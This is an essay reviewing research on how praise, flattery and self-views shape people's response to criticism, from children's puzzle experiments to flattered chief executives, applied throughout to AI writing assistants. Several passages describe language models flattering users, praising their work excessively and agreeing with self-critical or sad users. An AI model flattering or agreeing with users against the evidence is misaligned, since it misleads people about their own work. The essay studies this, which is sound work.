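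Gregg tested this by asking people whether they would believe feedback and whether they would want it to be true. In a study of 179 people, those with lower self-esteem were, if anything, less keen for criticism to be true. In another study, 141 students and parents imagined hearing someone's opinion of their looks or intelligence. People with negative self-views found criticism more plausible and praise less plausible (r of about 0.5), but everyone wanted the praise to be true and the criticism to be false. These reactions were imagined, and only about a quarter of those asked about their looks considered themselves unattractive, so the studies weaken Swann's account but don't refute it.

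The disagreement continued after the 2010 meta-analysis. Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011), in *Quantifying self-motives*, accepted that self-enhancement does not always prevail, citing depressed people's choice of critical feedback. Hart, Cease and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect*, still called it controversial to claim that depressed people seek to confirm a depressed identity. But they concluded from their own two preregistered studies that people who are more depressed reconstruct the past to seem more depressed.

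If Swann is right, a writer with a low opinion of her work has a reason to resist praise even when someone argues for it well. If Gregg is right, she would gladly accept the praise and only needs a reason to believe it. An AI assistant can now give her one in seconds by quoting her best sentences and explaining at length why they work. Researchers could test the two views by giving people undeserved praise, with and without good arguments for it, and checking whether the arguments lead people with low self-views to believe it as much as people with high self-views do.

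### Can repeated praise change a self-view?

Most of these experiments involve one or two comments from a stranger. Over months, other people can help maintain a person's self-view. In a study that Gregg reviews, students who were certain of their self-view and thought it important were more committed to living with roommates who shared it, even if it was negative. People also try to correct their spouse's mistaken impressions of them, including generous ones. Ashokkumar and Swann report that married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who rated them highly, and that later studies linked a spouse's failure to confirm a negative self-view with divorce.

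The average self-verification effect for separation and divorce was weak, at 0.14, in the low-risk studies that Kwang and Swann combined. None of the studies could assign people to spouses at random, and Gregg offers other explanations. For instance, people may report more intimacy with a partner who sees them as they see themselves because being understood is part of what intimacy means.

If friends and partners do help stabilise self-views, a flattering assistant should have less influence on a writer who also shows her drafts to people who know her work than on one whose only reader is the assistant. Some of the users whose comments appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) worried that constant validation could make people feel justified in cutting off relationships, which would remove this stabilising influence. The paper does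 not test whether this happens.

Researchers have had some success getting people with low self-esteem to accept praise. Ashokkumar and Swann describe experiments in which people wrote about why their partner admired them. Those with low self-esteem then felt better about themselves and the relationship, and the effects were detectable two weeks later. In other experiments, people with low self-esteem who wrote about why they had succeeded at something rated their ability more highly and persisted more after a later failure. Accepting their success seems to have helped them cope with failure, although they were reflecting on real successes, not on flattery.

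Keeping a compliment specific also makes it easier to accept. People with low self-esteem enjoyed a partner's compliment as much as anyone else if they thought of it as a remark about one thing they had done. This probably works because they don't compare the remark with their general view of themselves, but that may also leave their general view unchanged.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most of the excessive praise language models give is for something the user has produced, not for the user's character. A writer who would reject "you are brilliant" might accept "this paragraph is beautifully paced" several times a day. Nobody seems to know whether hundreds of such remarks would eventually change the writer's self-view. Ashokkumar and Swann acknowledge that decades of research have revealed little about how to raise self-esteem permanently.

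### What the theories predict about assistants

People with low self-views should enjoy an assistant's flattery but discount much of it. The gap between their own rating of their work and an editor's would then grow less than for someone who believed every word. Inflated praise should be especially easy for them to dismiss, since it is furthest from what they think. But discounting takes time and attention, and people often read an assistant's reply quickly, in the middle of another task. People who are tired or rushed may be easier to persuade than the participants who had time to reflect.

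In *User Detection and Response Patterns*, some users complained that ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless once it would validate any position, while others described its validation as healing. The theories would predict this mixture, but it doesn't confirm them, because anyone, whatever their self-view, can notice that an assistant praises everything. To test the prediction, researchers would need to measure people's self-views before they used the assistant.

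For people with high self-views, flattery satisfies both motives. It is pleasant and seems true, so they have little internal reason to question it. Gregg and colleagues found that people who wanted to hear good things about themselves also tended to want confirmation of what they already thought (r = 0.37), and that the wish for confirmation was stronger in people with higher self-esteem. If the 70% estimate is roughly right, most users probably have high self-views.

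Even people with positive self-views may accept only so much praise. In one study of married couples, they felt less close to spouses who rated them extremely highly. But the limit depends on how people currently see themselves, so gradual flattery might raise it. A writer who rates her prose 6 out of 10 might doubt an assistant that calls it a 10, but accept a 7 now and an 8 a few months later. No experiment described here has tested this sequence.

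An assistant can't leave its user, which makes it harder to predict whether the user will prefer praise or self-verification. The user can hear criticism from it without fearing abandonment, which should favour self-verification, as in a secure marriage. A writer with a low self-view might therefore prefer an assistant that points out her faults. But Kwang and Swann also think that people are wary of excessive praise because the person giving it may expect too much, be disappointed and leave. An assistant won't do that, so people could also be more comfortable with undeserved praise from it.

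An editor, unlike an AI assistant, can reject both the manuscript and the writer. If the risk of rejection makes people want praise, a writer who accepts harsh comments from an assistant may still want praise from her editor. Her reaction to the assistant would then be a poor guide to how well she tolerates criticism from people. The assistant could also help her by letting her find out safely that a draft is bad before she shows it to someone who can reject it.

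### A flatterer that agrees with self-criticism

So far, flattery has meant praise, but an assistant can also please people by agreeing with them. Suppose the writer says, "My dialogue is hopeless," when it is competent. A model that simply praises her would contradict her, while one that simply agrees would be sycophantic even though it calls her dialogue hopeless.

Researchers who instruct models to be sycophantic often ask for both praise and agreement. The most extreme instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tell a model to make users feel "confident, validated and affirmed" and to agree with whatever they believe. A model can't easily do both with a self-critical user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy as active affirmation of a user's views and reasoning, which would cover agreeing with such a user's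 low opinion of her own work. *Sycophantic Praise* cites research that found separate mechanisms inside models for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

Self-verification theory predicts that a writer with a low opinion of herself would see a model that agreed with her as perceptive and keep returning to it, even though it made her feel worse. Gregg would expect her to find it credible but wish it were wrong. Either way, the model would give her another reason to keep an inaccurate view of herself, which could be a serious problem if she is depressed.

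She never hears from the model that her work is worse than she already thinks. Asking for its criticism, believing it and returning for more is therefore weak evidence that she is unusually tolerant of criticism. A much better test would be her response to an editor who liked the dialogue but found a serious fault in the plot, which she had always considered her strength.

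## Does praise change how people respond to failure?

In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) reported six experiments with 412 American fifth graders. In four of them, they praised the children and then gave them bad news. They compared person praise, which credits a trait ("you are clever"), with process praise, which credits effort or method ("you checked each step"). In an earlier survey by Mueller and Dweck, 85% of parents thought that children who do well need praise for their ability to feel smart.

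### Success, praise and failure

The largest experiment had 128 children aged 10 to 12. Each child worked with an experimenter on ten puzzles, finding the missing piece of a pattern in each. After four minutes, the experimenter told the child that the score was very high, with at least 80% of the answers right. The children had actually solved about two-thirds of the puzzles they tried, so many of them heard an inflated score.

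One group then heard, "You must be smart at these problems," and another heard, "You must have worked hard at these problems." A comparison group heard only about the high score.

Next, the children said what kind of puzzle they would like to do if there was time at the end. They could choose puzzles that were easy or would make them look smart, or puzzles that would teach them a lot even if they didn't look so smart. Everyone then tried a much harder set, and the experimenter told them they had done "a lot worse". The children rated how much they had enjoyed the puzzles and how much they wanted to take them home, which Mueller and Dweck used as a measure of persistence. Finally, they tried a third set, about as hard as the first.

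| | Intelligence group | Effort group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose puzzles that were easy or would make them look smart | 67% | 8% | about half |
| Wanted to take the puzzles home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Enjoyed the puzzles (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Change in puzzles solved, first set to third | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

In the last row, the intelligence and effort groups differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. The comparison group falls roughly halfway between them, so praise for effort seems to have helped about as much as praise for intelligence hurt. But the comparison group had also heard that its score was very high, so the experiment can't show how children would have reacted with no praise at all.

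All three groups rated their own performance about equally, which suggests that they believed the bad news to the same degree, but they explained it differently. When the children divided up the blame on a coloured dial, the effort group put a third of it on not having worked hard enough, while the intelligence group put only about a seventh there. The intelligence group blamed a lack of ability more than the effort group did. The type of praise affected how well children coped with the bad news and what they did next, but not whether they accepted it.

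### Hidden scores and a second experimenter

In two of the other experiments, with 51 children each, Mueller and Dweck asked about enjoyment and persistence after the praise but without any failure. The groups gave much the same answers. If adults react the same way, a writer whose assistant calls her gifted would seem unaffected until her first bad review.

After the failure, each of the 88 children in one experiment could open either a folder of new strategies for solving the puzzles or a folder of other children's scores. In the intelligence group, 86% chose the scores, compared with 23% of the effort group. Most of the comparison group (62%) also chose the scores, so children often wanted to know how they ranked even when nobody had mentioned intelligence. The children then wrote a description of the puzzles for a child in another state whom they would never meet, and reported their own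 results. In the intelligence group, 38% overstated their score, compared with 13% of the effort group and 14% of the comparison group.

Another experiment, with 46 children, comes closest to testing spillover, where praise from one person affects how a child takes bad news from someone else. A second experimenter, who didn't know what praise each child had heard, delivered the bad news. Children in the intelligence group still enjoyed the puzzles less than those in the effort group (3.92 against 5.19) and still blamed their ability more. However, the bad news came only minutes after the praise, and each group had only about 15 children. In the final experiment, with 48 children, similar differences in enjoyment and performance appeared when the failure came on a different type of puzzle.

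The results were not completely consistent. The groups chose similar tasks in one of the four experiments that measured task choice, and they were about equally keen to continue after failure in another.

### How praise could turn failure into a verdict

Mueller and Dweck attribute their results to what praise teaches children about ability. An adult who sees ten puzzle answers and says "you must be smart" implies that a score reveals how intelligent someone is. The child may conclude that intelligence is fixed, a belief that Dweck later called a fixed mindset. People with a growth mindset believe they can develop their ability.

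A child with a fixed mindset has a reason to choose safe tasks, since success confirms the label "smart" and failure threatens it. Failure seems to the child to show low intelligence, which they think more work can't fix. They then enjoy the task less and do worse at it. A child praised for effort can blame the same failure on too little effort and try harder.

There is some evidence for the early steps. Children rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, with the statement that people have a certain amount of intelligence and can't do much to change it. After success, those praised for intelligence averaged 4.24 and those praised for effort averaged 2.19. In a different experiment, where the question came after failure, the averages were 4.13 and 2.56. The praise changed the children's answers to this question, but that doesn't show that the changed belief caused the poorer reactions to failure,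 because the praise could have affected the two separately.

The equivalent for the writer would be an assistant that tells her she has a gift. When her editor says the opening drags, she would take the remark as evidence about whether she has one. Feedback intervention theory also predicts that such praise draws her attention to herself, but Mueller and Dweck's account further predicts that she would see the fault as permanent.

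### Attempts to repeat the result

*You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (Li and Bates, 2019) tested these ideas in three studies with 624 Chinese children. The preprint, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge*, describes the studies in full. One study, of 190 children in Harbin, used nearly the same procedure as Mueller and Dweck but had no comparison group. After failure, children praised for effort did better than those praised for intelligence by 0.24 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the difference Mueller and Dweck found.

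Even this smaller difference is uncertain. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, was .064 in the preprint and .049 in the published version. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below .05. The preprint reports no significant difference in the children's choice of task, their enjoyment or their wish to take the puzzles home.

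The Harbin children found the first set of puzzles easy, and at least half of them got every one right, so they had earned their praise. Many of the American children in Mueller and Dweck's study had not earned theirs. However, Mueller and Dweck found that praise had similar effects on children who had scored well and those who had scored badly, which suggests that unearned praise did not make the American children more vulnerable.

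Li and Bates's other two studies also tested whether a fixed mindset explains the effect. They added a group who were told that people can't change their basic ability but get hard things done by working hard. If a fixed mindset harms performance, this message should have harmed it too. In one study, the type of message made no difference. In the other, on the easier of two final sets of puzzles, the effort group outscored the intelligence group by 0.26 standard deviations, while the group given the new message outscored the intelligence group by 0.36. On the harder set, the groups did about equally well. Where effort praise helps, it may do so simply by encouraging children to work.

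Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, found more support for Mueller and Dweck's original result with 103 fifth graders in Beijing, which makes it harder to attribute Li and Bates's weak effects to Chinese culture. Their experiment also included a group that was told how many answers were right but received no praise, which Mueller and Dweck's experiment lacked.

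After failure, children who had been told they were clever improved less than either of the other groups. They rated low ability as a cause of their failure 0.7 points higher on a six-point scale than the unpraised children did. They also reported more anxiety before the failure and spent less time on the final puzzles. Xing and colleagues interpret both as self-handicapping, in which people arrange an excuse for failure in advance. The anxiety might equally have been genuine, since the children had a new reputation to live up to.

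Praise for effort also had negative effects. Children who heard it reported more anxiety than unpraised children and explained their failure more defensively. Xing and colleagues had predicted this because children older than about 11 tend to see effort and ability as substitutes, so telling them "you must have worked hard" can imply that they needed to make up for a lack of ability. Adults might well interpret it the same way.

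### When "beautiful" becomes "incredibly beautiful"

Praise also varies in strength. Inflated praise uses extreme words such as "perfect" or "incredibly". In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) studied who receives inflated praise and how it affects them.

First, 712 adults, mostly parents, read about six imaginary children and wrote down how they would praise each one. They inflated a quarter of their praise overall. They inflated 33% of their praise for children described as having low self-esteem and 18% for those described as having high self-esteem (d = 0.46).

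The team then filmed 114 parents at home as they gave their own children 12 maths exercises. In about five minutes, parents praised their child six times on average, and again a quarter of the praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise (r = −0.23), even when the team accounted for how many exercises the child had solved.

To test the effects of praise, the researchers recruited 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum. Each child copied a Van Gogh painting and then received a handwritten note from a fictitious professional painter. Depending on the group, the note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or didn't mention its quality. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of pictures. Each pair had an easy picture and a difficult one that would teach them more.

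Children with lower self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures than children with higher self-esteem after inflated praise, but more after plain praise. Without praise, self-esteem made no clear difference. The effects were modest: for each standard deviation that self-esteem fell, children chose about 0.25 fewer difficult pictures after inflated praise and slightly over 0.25 more after plain praise. Saying "incredibly beautiful" instead of "beautiful" made a significant difference only for two groups. Children well below average in self-esteem, perhaps a tenth of the sample, chose fewer difficult pictures after the inflated version, while those moderately above average, perhaps three in ten, chose more.

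The children found the inflated note just as sincere as the plain one, whatever their self-esteem, although self-verification theory suggests that people with low self-views dismiss extravagant praise. They could still have thought the painter was sincere but mistaken. Brummelman and colleagues favour a different explanation, that "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard for the next drawing. In their view, confident children welcome the chance to shine again, while those who are insecure worry that they will disappoint. A writer whose AI assistant called her last chapter extraordinary might avoid showing anyone the next one for the same reason, even if she didn't believe the assistant when it called her gifted.

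The children in the museum hadn't failed at anything when they chose. *Parental praise and children's exploration* (Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij, 2022) examined what happens after failure. Children wearing virtual-reality headsets copied a line 60 times without seeing their own strokes, and after each attempt they received a signal showing whether they had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent told them that they had done well or "incredibly well", or gave no praise. The researchers then measured how much the children varied their movements after each failure, because trying something different is one way to use negative feedback. They could analyse data from 192 children.

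Inflated praise had no detectable effect, even on children with low self-esteem. Plain praise led those children to try more new movements after failing, but led children with high self-esteem to try fewer. Together, the two experiments provide stronger evidence that plain praise helps children with low self-esteem than that inflated praise does harm.

### Does mindset matter as much as the theory requires?

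If person praise does harm by teaching a fixed mindset, lessons that teach a growth mindset should help students cope with setbacks and learn more. Many schools have tried such lessons, and researchers disagree sharply about how well they work.

*To What Extent and Under Which Circumstances Are Growth Mind-Sets Important* (Sisk, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2018) combined studies of 57,155 students and found that growth-mindset lessons had a weak average effect on achievement (d = 0.08). Students who were poor or at risk of failing seemed to benefit more. The effect was significant in studies where the lessons had failed to change students' mindsets but not in studies where they had succeeded, which is hard to explain if the lessons work by changing mindsets.

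Two larger reviews followed and reached opposite conclusions. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement*, attributed the apparent benefits to poor study design, poor reporting and bias. Burnette and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions*, found a benefit when the lessons were delivered as planned to the students the original researchers expected to gain most. Burnette and colleagues' estimate for other students was much smaller, according to *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*.

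| Meta-analysis | Studies or students included | Average effect on achievement (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Sisk and colleagues | All | 0.08 |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | All 63 studies | 0.05 |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | 13 studies in which mindsets changed | 0.04 |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | 6 studies of the highest quality | 0.02 |
| Burnette and colleagues | Students expected to gain most | 0.14 |
| Burnette and colleagues | Other students | 0.04 |

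The estimates for students in general are similar. The main dispute is over the 0.14 figure. If it is correct, a randomly chosen student who took the lessons would have only about a 54% chance of outscoring one who did not. Burnette and colleagues expect effects in future studies of similar students to range widely, from −0.08 to 0.35.

Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, defended the search for groups that benefit from growth mindset interventions. They argued that researchers should ask how much effects vary, not just whether an effect exists. When they reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data with Burnette and colleagues' method, they found a benefit for students at risk.

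In *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) replied that Tipton and colleagues had altered information from 22 of the 63 studies, often without explanation. They also objected that researchers may pick the group "expected to gain most" after seeing the results, which would inflate the 0.14. In 94% of the studies, the lessons differed from the control activity in some way besides teaching a growth mindset. Authors with a known financial interest were two and a half times as likely to report a benefit.

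These criticisms don't refute every positive result. *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* describes a preregistered trial in a nationally representative sample of American secondary schools. An online lesson of less than an hour raised the grades of lower-achieving students when their classmates' norms supported its message. The data were collected independently, which makes bias a less likely explanation.

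School grades are an indirect measure of how people take criticism, because they also depend on teaching, health, family and much else. More direct tests of the theory have also given weak results. Macnamara and Burgoyne cite a 2013 meta-analysis in which a growth mindset correlated only weakly with wanting to learn (r = 0.19). In a 2020 study they ran with a colleague, students with more of a growth mindset were slightly less resilient after failure (r = −0.12). Li and Bates found a similar small disadvantage on hard puzzles in one study and no such disadvantage in the next.

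Praise could still affect how people respond to failure without changing their mindset. It might set a standard they fear they won't meet, as Brummelman and colleagues suggest, or they might use it to judge whether to try harder. But a writer's belief that talent is fixed is a poor predictor of how she will take her editor's review.

### From schoolchildren to adult users

Dweck has reported harm from intelligence praise in children from age four to adolescence. *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, her article for the educators' organisation ASCD, describes a short burst of pride followed by "a long string of negative consequences". The 1998 experiments, however, recorded many such consequences, but only within a single short session. The children heard one sentence of praise, failed a few minutes later and finished soon afterwards. The experimenters then explained that the hard puzzles were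 meant for older children and made sure everyone left feeling proud.

There is less evidence about adults. Xing and colleagues cite a study in which effort praise improved undergraduates' performance. Brummelman and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which very high test scores made people with low self-esteem fear future failure, much as the idea of a raised standard would predict. Undergraduates also took part in the experiments in *The Negative Effect of Ability-Focused Praise on the "Praiser's" Intrinsic Motivation*, but they gave the praise, so the results don't show how adults react to receiving it.

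Adults have reasons to react less strongly to praise than children do. A fifth grader trying a new kind of puzzle has no idea how good he is at it until an adult at his school tells him. A forty-year-old writer can weigh an AI assistant's compliment against years of rejections and acceptances. If she has used the assistant for long, she also knows that it compliments everyone.

Other differences could make the effect stronger. The assistant may praise her every day, and Brummelman and colleagues say they don't know whether children get used to frequent praise or become more sensitive to it. Studies of parents' praise over several years give some indication. Praise also seems to affect children even when it doesn't come from a trusted adult in the room. In the museum, it came in a note, which is not very different from a line of text on a screen. The children had seen the stranger who wrote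 it only on video, and the two versions of the note differed by one word.

The children in Mueller and Dweck's experiments were also told they had done badly without getting any advice, whereas an editor usually says what is wrong. A writer may therefore take a review better than these experiments suggest.

### What an assistant should and shouldn't say

The clearest prediction is that person praise, such as "You're a born novelist", will leave a writer worse prepared for a harsh review than praise for a specific edit, such as "Cutting the second paragraph got us into the scene faster". Li and Bates's result suggests that any difference from a single remark would be small, nearer 0.2 standard deviations than 1.3.

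However, when language models praise excessively, they mostly praise what the user has made rather than the user. Mueller and Dweck didn't test this kind of praise, so the drawing experiment is a better guide. If its results apply here, "this chapter is stunning" will make an insecure writer more cautious about what she attempts next and a confident writer bolder, while "this chapter is good" will have the opposite effects. Toning down an assistant's praise for everyone would then help some users and discourage others.

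Process praise also has a practical problem. An assistant can compare two drafts and say what a revision achieved, but it usually can't see how hard the writer worked. "You clearly put so much effort into this" is therefore a guess, and it is probably wrong if the assistant wrote half the draft. Xing and colleagues' unpraised group suggests the plainer option of reporting what works without congratulating anyone, as in "The reader can tell from this exchange that the brother is lying."

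Insecure users may be the least likely to get an answer without inflated praise. Adults, presumably out of kindness, inflate their praise most for the children it seems to make more cautious. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models agree too readily with users who sound sad. If assistants adjust their praise in the same way, a writer who apologises for her draft will be more likely to hear that it is incredible.

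## What happens to people who are praised or flattered for years?

Each of the praise experiments with children lasted no more than one session. To study the effects of years of praise, researchers have had to follow people through their ordinary lives, and they can't choose which children have flattering mothers or which executives have flattering boards. Parents and colleagues also adjust their praise to the person they are praising. If flattered people turn out differently from others, the flattery may have changed them, or they may have been flattered because they were already different.

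### Parents who inflate their praise

*When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (Brummelman et al., 2017) describes a study of 120 Dutch parents and their children, aged 7 to 11. The researchers observed how much inflated praise the parents gave, and used questionnaires six months apart to track the children's self-esteem and narcissism. Children with high self-esteem are satisfied with themselves, while narcissistic children feel superior to others and entitled to special treatment.

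Inflated praise might set standards that children can't meet and so lower their self-esteem, much as Brummelman had suggested after the drawing experiment at the museum. Or children might take the praise literally and come to think they are better than everyone else. The results gave some support to both ideas. Children whose parents inflated their praise more had lower self-esteem later. Inflated praise also predicted more narcissism, but only in children with high self-esteem. Plain praise predicted neither outcome.

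The main rival explanation is that parents inflate their praise because they can see a child is insecure. In the 2014 home recordings, parents did give more inflated praise to children with lower self-esteem. Adjusting for a child's earlier self-esteem only partly solves this problem, because a parent who sees the child every day may notice his confidence slipping long before it shows up on a questionnaire. The lack of any link with plain praise makes it less likely that the results simply reflect how much parents praise, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because a worried parent might well say "incredible" instead of "good".

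Even if inflated praise lowers self-esteem, it may not lower tolerance for criticism. In Ayduk's mock interviews, criticism raised blood pressure less in students with low self-esteem than in those with high self-esteem. A writer who lost confidence this way might be less shaken by a harsh review, but also less willing to send out her manuscript.

### Parents who think their child is special

In 2015, Brummelman and colleagues published *Origins of narcissism in children*, a larger Dutch study that examined what parents believe about their children. It followed 565 children, also aged 7 to 11 at the start, who completed four surveys six months apart, as did their parents (415 mothers and 290 fathers). Parents rated their agreement with statements that measured overvaluation, the belief that one's child is more special and more deserving than other children.

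The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which asks whether one thing predicts later changes in another. In simplified form:

later narcissism = a × earlier narcissism + b × earlier overvaluation

Children whose parents overvalued them became more narcissistic than their earlier scores predicted. A lack of parental warmth did not predict narcissism. Parental warmth predicted self-esteem, but overvaluation did not.

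The effect of parents' overvaluation on children's narcissism seems to have been small. Knowt's *Origins of Narcissism in Children*, a set of student notes on the paper, gives the regression coefficient (b) as 0.066 for fathers and 0.068 for mothers. If these second-hand figures are in the questionnaires' own units, a child whose parent scored one point higher on overvaluation would score about 0.07 points higher on narcissism six months later.

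Small effects can accumulate over the years, but in this model they level off. If 60% of any difference in narcissism carries over from one survey to the next (a = 0.6), a constant one-point difference in overvaluation would eventually produce a difference in narcissism of 0.07 / (1 − 0.6), or about 0.18 points. This is more than twice the six-month effect.

Genes could explain some of the link. Twin studies attribute between 23% and 59% of the variation in narcissism to genetic differences, according to Sadri and Yates (2026) in *Maternal narcissism during childhood and adolescent narcissism*. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye* notes in its review of earlier work that narcissistic parents tend to overvalue their children, so a child may inherit the trait from the same parent who admires him. The link held when Brummelman and colleagues accounted for the parents' own narcissism, according to Ohio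 State University's *How parents may help create their own little narcissists*, but a parent's score on one questionnaire is a poor measure of the child's genes. The researchers accepted that narcissism is "partly the result of genetics", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Telling kids they're special may foster narcissism* (2015).

*My Child Is God's Gift to Humanity* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2015) found that overvalued children were no more intelligent than others and performed no better, which makes it less plausible that their parents simply had exceptional children. Overvaluation resembles sycophancy in that both rate people more highly than they merit.

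However, overvaluing parents tend to approve of their children on condition that the children live up to high expectations, according to *Early physiological indicators of narcissism and self‐esteem in children*. For example, such parents endorse the statement that they would be disappointed if their child were just a "regular" child. The children may therefore worry about falling short. A flattering assistant, by contrast, will be just as friendly about a dull chapter as about a good one, so a writer has less reason to fear losing its approval.

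The separate results for warmth and overvaluation suggest that an assistant could be kind to the writer without telling her she is exceptional. If adults responded to an assistant as children do to parents, such kindness would support her self-esteem without encouraging her to feel superior.

### How narcissistic people take criticism

Neither Dutch study measured how the children reacted to criticism. The argument that praise makes people worse at taking criticism therefore relies on separate research into how narcissistic people behave when someone challenges them.

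*Pandora's Box* summarises a meta-analysis of 437 studies, with 123,043 participants, in which more narcissistic people were more aggressive. The link was present even without provocation, but it was stronger when someone had provoked them. The aggression included bullying, verbal attacks and taking anger out on a bystander.

One explanation comes from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut, who in 1972 described "narcissistic rage" as a way of defending a grandiose self-image against shame. Researchers now often distinguish grandiose narcissism, marked by open feelings of superiority, from vulnerable narcissism, marked by insecurity and greater sensitivity to slights. *An Appraisal of Narcissistic Rage Through Path Modeling* reports that vulnerable narcissism was associated with anger, hostility and both verbal and physical aggression, while grandiose narcissism was associated only with physical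 aggression. The difference matters for the argument about praise because the Dutch researchers' examples of what overvalued children learn, such as "I am superior to others", sound grandiose.

Research on narcissism covers only part of tolerance for criticism. Aggression shows that someone bears criticism badly, but an angry writer may still take the advice and cut a slow opening the next morning. Provocation in these studies can also mean an insult rather than reasoned criticism such as an editor's letter. Psychiatrists count sensitivity to criticism among the features of narcissistic personality disorder, so the two are partly connected by definition. Scientific American's *Too Much Praise Promotes Narcissism* points out, however, that the Dutch children's questionnaires measured ordinary personality traits, such as wanting admiration, and not the disorder.

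The predicted effect is also smaller because it depends on two correlations, which multiply. If praise correlated with narcissism at 0.2, and narcissism correlated with angry reactions to criticism at 0.2, praise would correlate with angry reactions at only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 by this route. Flattery could still have a larger effect by another route, such as raising the writer's rating of her work above her editor's.

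### Early praise for effort

In the longest follow-up of everyday praise, Elizabeth Gunderson and her colleagues reported in 2013 that parents who gave their toddlers more process praise had children who, five years later, believed more strongly that people can develop their abilities. Gunderson, Donnellan and colleagues note in *The Specificity of Parenting Effects* (2018) that the total amount of praise did not predict this belief. If the same applied to adults, the kind of praise an assistant gives would matter more than how often it gives it.

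A later study by Gunderson and colleagues connected early praise with achievement in fourth grade, at about age 10. But process praise was not directly related to achievement, according to *Peer Feedback Reflects the Mindset and Academic Motivation of Learners*. The connection depended on the children's beliefs about ability, and meta-analyses have found that teaching students a growth mindset has little effect on their grades. Parents who praise effort may also differ in other ways, such as how much they help with schoolwork, and they also pass on their genes.

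In the 2018 paper, Gunderson and colleagues analysed two existing datasets, of 317 and 282 schoolchildren, to study criticism as well as praise. Children who said their parents praised them more were keener to learn for its own sake, and those who said their parents criticised them more tended to see intelligence as fixed. When the researchers separated the types of praise and criticism in the second dataset, only process praise predicted the wish to learn, and only person criticism, which blames a trait, predicted the fixed view of intelligence.

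These results give some reason to doubt that frequent criticism makes people more resilient. Gunderson and colleagues also cite a study of high-school students in which parental criticism predicted greater worry about mistakes. However, the 2018 data are children's own reports from a single point in time. A child who enjoys a challenge may remember more encouragement, and parents may become more critical after bad reports from school, as the researchers suggest. The data also conflict with the usual theory about praise, because children who thought intelligence could grow were no more eager to learn than those who thought it was fixed.

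### Chief executives and their flatterers

The best long-term evidence on what flattery does to adults comes from large American companies. Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed chief executives in January 2001 and followed their companies for several years (*Set up for a Fall*, 2011). Their final sample was 451 executives who had been in the job for at least a year and stayed for at least three more.

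Executives may not be reliable judges of whether people flatter them, so the team also surveyed the likely flatterers. These were mostly directors and senior managers from other companies, and 3,135 of them replied. They reported, for example, that in the past year they had complimented the executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight an average of 3.64 times. They had also expressed agreement with a strategic view they didn't fully share an average of 3.31 times.

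To measure overconfidence, Park's team asked executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership, asked their colleagues to rate them too, and subtracted the colleagues' rating from the executive's. This is like the gap between the writer's rating of her prose and her editor's. The team then tracked how much each company changed its strategy over the next two years, using its debt, its range of products, and its spending on things such as advertising, research and equipment.

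| | Correlation with flattery |
|---|---|
| Executive's self-rating minus colleagues' rating | 0.24 |
| Change in strategy over the next two years | −0.29 |
| Colleagues' rating of the executive's ability | −0.03 |
| Seeking advice from people who were not friends | 0.01 |
| Seeking advice from people with a different background | −0.01 |

Executives who were flattered more were more overconfident, and overconfident executives changed strategy less. They were more reluctant to change when their company was doing worse than its competitors, which is when a change was most likely to be necessary. Those companies then tended to keep doing badly.

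The flattered executives heard about as many negative reports on performance, competitors and the opinions of investors and others as less flattered executives did, and they asked for advice about as often. Of the four responses to criticism, the one that differed was using it. The researchers argue that an overconfident executive accepts that results are poor but blames the economy, or subordinates who carried out the plan badly. A writer could do the same with her editor's letter by agreeing that readers will find the opening slow but blaming their short attention spans.

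The team tried harder than most researchers to rule out other explanations. They accounted for the company's size and earlier results, the independence of its board, press coverage, friendships, and the colleagues' opinion of the executive's ability. The results also held when they accounted for signs of narcissism, the executive's need for deference, and, among 313 executives with enough data, overconfidence a year earlier.

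They still couldn't assign flattery at random. An executive who has made clear that he will stick to his strategy is likely to hear a lot of agreement with it, and his stubbornness would then explain both the flattery and the unchanged strategy. Controlling for his earlier overconfidence helps, but it wouldn't account for a commitment he had made only that year. The same round of surveys also measured both flattery and overconfidence, so it is less certain which of those came first than it is for flattery and strategy.

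Flattered executives were eventually more likely to lose their jobs. In poorly performing companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the estimated likelihood of dismissal by 64%. This estimate is much less certain than the finding about strategy because it depends on a series of statistical links, from flattery to overconfidence, then to unchanged strategy, poor results and finally dismissal.

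Resentment among the flatterers may also have contributed. In a later field study described in INSEAD Knowledge, Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald found that managers who flatter their chief executive quickly come to resent him or her. Resentful managers might do less to protect an executive in trouble. This danger doesn't carry over to an AI assistant, which has no career to advance by flattery and no reason to turn against its user afterwards.

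### How much flattery is that?

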